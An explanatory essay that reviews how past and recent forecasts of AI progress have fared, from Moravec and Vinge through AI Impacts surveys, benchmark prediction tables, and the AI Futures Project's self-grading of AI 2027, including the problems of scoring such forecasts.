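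Later forecasters tried to use a trend instead of intuition. In the main collection, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating computing power to the level of the human brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to have that much power by 2030.

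Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the same trend in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", as quoted in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*. This was wrong, since the thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far from superhuman at most things. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that still has four years to run. He added those years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

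In 1950, Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his test about 30% of the time by convincing a judge in conversation that they were human. His prediction did not come true. Ray Kurzweil, who also relied on computing trends, has long predicted that a computer will pass the test by 2029. Whether one has done so depends on the test's conditions, such as how long the judges may talk to the machine and how much they know about AI.

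Computing power did grow enormously, so these forecasters chose a reliable trend. They had much less evidence about how much computing power intelligence would need, or whether researchers would know how to use it. The AI Futures Project has a similar problem today in estimating the time horizon that an automated coder needs.

In 2011 J. Storrs Hall wrongly predicted that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professionals within a decade. In 2021 the leading language models could not reliably write a working program of any length, let alone run a research project.

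### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI programs have since become good at finding particular diseases on scans, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. A radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, discusses it with other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

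Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the job. AI companies could similarly keep their researchers long after AI outperforms them at most of their tasks. If so, their headcount would be a poor test of whether a forecast of automated research had come true.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance of arrival by then if the predictor gave one. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted, so the dates do not all refer to the same event.

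Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 34% of these put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They rejected the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

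The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not record who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were predictions coded as relying on "expert authority", one of several ways of justifying a date, so an AI researcher who gave an argument or a model could be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

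Armstrong then counted again, this time by the predictor's field:

| Group | Predictions of AI in 10 to 25 years | Predictions of AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He thought every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among futurists and people who work on general AI. Those who work on general AI may know more about the subject, but many presumably chose it because they expected success.

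The collection is also a biased sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a series of interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012.

Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compared experts' forecasts with those of non-experts. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among roboticists and 2039 among non-experts. The experts were more cautious than the public, but this does not show that they were more accurate.

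The joke that advanced AI is always the same number of years away does not fit recent surveys of AI researchers well. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to about 18 in the 2024 survey, though the latest figure is within the range used in the joke.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Besides general questions, they asked about 32 tasks, putting each to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

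Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. The table shows the researchers' median dates and the results from Levermore (2023) for some of these tasks.

| Task | Median date | Publicly achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
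| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarcraftII players at least half the time | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | No |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | Yes |
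| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 2034 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | No |

The Go forecast was about when AI would learn the game as efficiently as a person. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol when the survey began, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, whereas Lee had played perhaps 50,000.

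Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which penalises confident errors. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. Shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

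That good average combines errors in both directions. According to the medians Levermore used, AI was more likely than not to have achieved eight of the tasks. It had achieved four of them, but not folding laundry or three video-game tasks. It had also achieved six of the 24 less likely tasks, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The researchers had expected each of these six to take about ten years.

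Levermore published his scores on 1 March 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 and its successors could probably have earned high marks for a school history essay, about three years ahead of the median forecast. Translation seems to have arrived roughly when forecast. The largest error may be in mathematics, where the results of October 2026 suggest that AI will reach the milestone forecast for 2059 decades early, if it has not done so already. People could still dispute that, because the question requires a system to come up with the theorems by itself and routinely.

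The coding result is limited evidence about automated research, because the task was to write something like a short sorting program from a specification and examples. None of the 32 tasks involved building or maintaining a large piece of software.

Vaguer forecasts are almost impossible to score. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but there is no agreed list of human tasks to check it against.

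### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

In the 2023 round, respondents' date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. The first survey, in 2016, found a similar gap of 77 years. Most respondents that year answered a question about machines doing all tasks (high-level machine intelligence), and their median date was 2061. A smaller group answered a question about all occupations (full automation of labour), and their median was 2138. Grace and colleagues found a larger gap of 104 years in the 2022 round.

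The two questions went to different people, so the 77-year gap does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so chance differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Respondents may have interpreted the questions differently, for example by picturing a list of separate skills for one and a whole working life for the other.

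Respondents also forecast when particular jobs, including AI researcher, would be automated. The median for AI researcher was 80 years among those who had taken their first degree in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, which gives dates from about 2096 to 2140. Yet the survey's main forecast implies that machines will be able to do AI research by 2061. How far opinion has moved towards the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 therefore depends on which survey question is used as the starting point.

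Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. When respondents were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, their median answer was 40 years away, but when they were asked how likely it was within 40 years, their median answer was 30%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer because they did not know which was more accurate.

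The main forecast also differed widely depending on where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts did not predict people's answers. If expertise in machine learning had determined the dates, one would expect seniority and citations to predict them better than place of study.

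### Which way could today's forecasts be wrong?

Early forecasters such as Simon and Good were too optimistic about general ability, while researchers in 2016 were too pessimistic about several language and coding tasks. Automated AI research needs both kinds of skill. People who think it is mostly coding can therefore cite the 2016 forecasts as a reason to expect it early, while those who think it depends on research taste can cite Simon's and Good's forecasts as a reason to expect it late.

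Each record also contains fewer independent errors than it seems to. Many early AI researchers believed that a program that could play great chess would have captured the essence of intelligence, so their failed forecasts partly repeat one mistake. Most of the language and coding tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast after 2016 benefited from the same advance, large language models. If the researchers failed to foresee that advance, their forecasts for all of those tasks would have been too late.

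The scoring is also one-sided. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of when it will arrive can only be proved too early. A 1970 forecast that it would arrive in 2100, for example, cannot yet be proved wrong. The bias is reversed for tasks with distant forecast dates. By 2026, a forecast of 2059 can only have been proved too late.

Today's forecasters have more data than Simon did, but the forecasts based on computing power also used data and still failed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. This is only a modest reason to favour forecasters who publish a model, because they still have to guess many of its inputs.

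Quick feedback may help forecasters more. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts tend to perform well when they soon find out whether they were right, which hardly any early AI forecaster did. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores or coding speed-up can correct a mistake within months, while someone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive has to wait until that date passes.

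## How have forecasts made since 2021 fared?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and how much money it would earn. They have more often overestimated how much and how quickly it would affect jobs, politics and public opinion. Their record on automated research is mixed and incomplete. The boldest forecasts are not due until 2027 or later, and nobody measures researchers' speed well enough to judge some of the others.

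### Benchmark scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected a top score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks.

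The table compares later forecasts with results. The five survey rows give the median answers of 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed jointly with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Cotra's forecast comes from AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help judge forecasts and tells readers to check its sources. The other figures are also medians, except the one from *AI 2027*, which is a scenario.

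| What was forecast | Made | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 2021 | 12.7% | About 50% | 37 points too low |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
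| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 (FRI's experts) | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
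| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too low by a factor of about 1.7 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (FRI's experts) | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | About 4 hours in spring 2026 | Too slow by about seven months |

A forecast's error can look small in percentage points but be much larger in time. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro about five years before FRI's median expert had expected a model to reach that score.

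The AI Digest respondents did much better than the earlier groups. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were inclined to predict high scores in a year when scores rose quickly. They also had recent news to work from, since OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% around the time of the survey. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than the rest, but the difference may be due to chance.

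The forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Few explained their answers, but some of those who did said the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

Steinhardt's forecasts improved after the first contest. For 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell at the 66th, both close to the middle of the range he expected. Other forecasters again underestimated progress.

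Even forecasters with strong records can soon be wrong. Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November tests put the best models at about a working week, which is above her first forecast, but her second will probably turn out too high.

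### How far can a survey date move?

The median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved earlier by two years between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, 12 years between 2022 and 2023, and five years between 2023 and 2024. The date for full automation of labour moved nearly half a century earlier between 2022 and 2023.

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their forecast should already account for anything they can foresee. If nothing surprising happens, a median date should drift later as years pass without the event. Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates therefore suggest that the researchers had been too cautious. The evidence is weak, though, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight.

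AI Impacts ran its 2022 round a few months before ChatGPT came out, but machine-learning researchers could already have used the language models behind it. Much of the 12-year jump in the 2023 round must therefore come from researchers noticing what the technology could do, or from different people answering. If one year's news can move the median that far, no single round is accurate to within a decade. The surveys are better evidence that expectations have shifted than of when the event will happen.

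Individual forecasters' dates also move a lot. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025. It moved to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by that August. In December 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, chose later dates partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. The size of that speedup surprised the group in November 2026, and its forecast that month brought the date back to roughly 2027.

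### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits it with getting most of the following years right and lists two timing errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

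He was wrong in the other direction about politics. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has not been as effective as he feared.

This is an impressive record for a detailed five-year forecast, but the review is not independent, since Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. People also singled out the 2021 scenario in retrospect because it had done well, so its success overstates how predictable the period was.

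### Three grades for AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have compared *AI 2027* with events three times. In February 2026 they concluded that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put it at 70% to 90% and used 75% in their forecasts. In November they wrote that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

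The first grade, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), is an average of very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| A company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two versions of the trend | Close to the lower one | 104% or 66% |
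| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted, though the largest training run may not have grown | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | Little higher than the authors' original estimate for early 2025 | 17% |

There are two figures for time horizons because the group had shared a graph with an error. Progress kept up with a typical path from the actual model but fell well behind the one on the graph.

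The 17% is measured from a starting estimate that the AI Futures Project now thinks was too high, so it can understate how fast AI's contribution grew. When the group published the scenario, METR's finding that AI tools slowed developers down had not come out. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 20% faster and expects that to reach 40% a year later. In fact, AI makes research only 10% faster at the start and 22% faster a year later. The gain has slightly more than doubled, close to the forecast doubling. But measured from the original 20%, it has risen only two points of an expected 20, so the grader records 10% of the predicted pace. In comments at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo says the slope was similar to what he had expected but the whole line was lower.

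The August grade of 75% is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group removed predictions that had expired and scored companies' public and internal research speed-ups separately. Lifland and colleagues say their largest error was about public attention to AI, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it. They were also wrong about China's government, which in the scenario consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026. But the scenario's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was close to the four months they estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

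The November result concerns only AI's contribution to the pace of progress, which is why it looks inconsistent with the August one. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world would have covered about 14 months of the story in the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026, reaching the scenario's June 2026, five months behind. On AI's contribution alone, it had reached the scenario's April 2027.

The figures also measure different things. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, that would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates to derive a figure of 1.7 for overall progress. That is a larger speedup than the scenario's, because under the same assumption it would require software research to go about 2.4 times as fast.

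Some of the change between August and November came from new information. In August, the group had no access to Anthropic's internal data, and the company's private estimate of its acceleration was already close to two. If the speed-up was higher than the group assumed, its August grade for research was too low. The November grade could just as easily be too high, because at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, and *AI 2027* would again have predicted faster progress than occurred.

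The scenario's forecast for time horizons now looks much too fast. The central path from its model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. Naam's conversion from index scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models, which is almost four doublings short, or about 15 months behind at four months per doubling. The path was on schedule in early 2026, at a horizon of about an hour, because its steepest part was still to come. To stay on it, the horizon had to double every six or seven weeks for the rest of the year.

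### Can the group grade itself fairly?

The AI Futures Project chose which of its predictions to grade, what evidence to use and how to average the results, but its numerical grading does not look lenient. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, where it had done well. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75%, or a median of 84%. It averaged by category instead, which lowered the grade, and it left in the 17% that came from correcting its own starting point. It also published a spreadsheet so that others could make different choices.

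The group judges the scenario's qualitative predictions more generously, calling most of them on pace. Some of these were easy predictions, as the group itself says of one passage on how companies train models to follow instructions. Others are hard to prove wrong. For example, the scenario describes AI agents in 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which would fit almost any mixture of good and bad results. The scenario also gave the leading American company an advantage of three to nine months over its rivals. The group put the advantage at zero to two months, but one reader pointed out that it didn't say which company was leading.

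The grades also cover the less controversial part of the scenario. *AI 2027* describes steadily improving models in a fairly normal economy until early 2027. After that, AI automates coding and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year. A reader at Second Thoughts objects that being right about the first part does not imply being right about the second. Someone who expected the feedback loop to stall could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. The economist Matthew Barnett, for example, expected the scenario to look about right until around 2029, but also expected US economic growth to stay below 15% a year over that period.

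### Forecasts about research

The following forecasts relate more closely to automated research than forecasts of benchmark scores do. The LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and judges predictions each year, records the first, third and last.

| Forecast | Made | Probability | Position in November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | March 2025 | None given | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too fast by at least eight months |
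| An automated research intern by September 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Company target | OpenAI says it met the target | None, on OpenAI's definition |
| A 50% time horizon of two weeks by the start of 2028 (Greenblatt) | 2025 | Central expectation | About one working week | Too slow by about nine months, on the current trend |
| AI progress speeds up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Greenblatt) | | Expected range | About 2 at Anthropic, of which AI accounts for 1.7 | Probably too low |
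| Researchers at an AI company become ten times as fast by January 2027 | January 2025 | 20% | Estimates from 1.4 to 12 | Unresolved |
| "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) | 2025 | "Expect" | Not yet due | |

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. jessicata judges this "False in the relevant sense", because a script can generate any number of useless lines and the relevant measure is code that companies use. One reader replied that counting lines is a natural way to measure code. Another linked to an analysis that found the claim false even for Anthropic's own lines of code. Anthropic has since come close to 90%, so Amodei predicted the trend correctly but expected it too soon. The claim about code in general is harder to judge, as Alphabet's latest figure for Google is 50%.

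By contrast, Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, which Mowshowitz reports, was probably too low, though its upper end matches the bottom of METR's plausible range. METR examined only Anthropic, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Greenblatt if he meant the whole industry.

The tenfold forecast is the most relevant to the claim that AI will multiply researchers' productivity. In January 2025 one forecaster gave a tenfold increase about a 20% chance by January 2027, or 25% with extra time for staff to adopt the tools. A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that AI might double the productivity of research labour, but not that the increase would be tenfold.

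With weeks to go, the answer depends on which evidence one accepts. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, which would mean yes. Cotra's calculation gives about ten, which is too close to call. Correcting the staff's figure for people's tendency to overrate their own speed gives about eight, and OpenAI's trade-off survey implies less than two, so either of those would mean no. No laboratory keeps a comparable team working without AI, so the question will still be unsettled in January. On most of these estimates, the sceptic's limit of a doubling looks too low for Anthropic.

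Even a clear answer would be weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04, which is good (lower is better), and a forecast of 5% gets 0.0025. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to show which forecaster had better judgement.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" can be read in more than one way. The company expects systems that match Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can work through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. A reader of jessicata's list points out that this doesn't imply Nobel-level discoveries, which take years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a testable version of the prediction about a 6% chance, though Anthropic could still claim success under a looser reading.

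### Do the errors run one way?

The benchmark forecasts were usually too low, but some were too high. Both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench. One prediction on jessicata's list was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%. People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress seem to have predicted the pace of progress in 2025 roughly correctly, while broader expert panels expected too little progress.

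Forecasters have often overestimated how quickly AI would have effects outside the laboratory. One person predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

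Revenue is a large exception. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but this does not explain the miss, because many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

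They also underestimated at least one danger, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High during 2025, which it did. A model could qualify as High by giving useful help to someone with basic training, not only by inventing a new threat, which many had argued AI would struggle to do.

"Too slow on benchmarks, too fast in the real world" is therefore only partly right. Forecasts were too fast where the outcome required many people to change their jobs or opinions, and too slow where a company could sell a better model to customers who already wanted it. Automated research resembles the second case in that the companies build the tools, use them and need nobody else's permission. But it also requires judgement that benchmarks barely test, and the few forecasts of it that have come due have missed in both directions.

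### Problems of scoring

Much of the apparent bias depends on whose forecasts people collect. Most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata judged were too optimistic about AI. She attributes this partly to selection, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect striking progress. A collection of predictions by people who expected little to happen would have the opposite bias.

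Vague wording lets the same result count as a success and a failure. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours by February, so he was right if succeeding half the time is enough. At 80% success, even Mythos Preview had a time horizon of only about four hours. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 first judged the prediction clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

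Scorekeepers also make mistakes. AI Prophecy Index marks as correct a prediction that large technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. But it counts the total revenue of three cloud-computing businesses, much of which comes from ordinary storage and computing. *Situational Awareness*, a forum scorecard of forecasts by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that experts' median date for AGI fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. The 2033 date matches the one it gives for users of the forecasting site Metaculus. It gives 2040 for AI researchers, and the survey it appears to cite, by Grace and colleagues, reported 2047.

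Some of the most important claims cannot be scored yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores get exact grades, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

Counting correct forecasts also overstates how much we learn from them. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, because a generally better model scores higher on all of them. A forecaster who correctly guessed the year's overall rate of progress would look accurate on all five because of that one guess.

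In 2020 Cotra published a forecast of transformative AI based on the computing power of the brain. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Scott Alexander's later review puts the true figure at about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at her rate and more than 240 times as efficient at his. She had taken her estimate mainly from one paper about a fairly easy image-recognition task, and had said it was the part of the forecast she was least sure of. Several smaller errors were in the same direction and added to this one.
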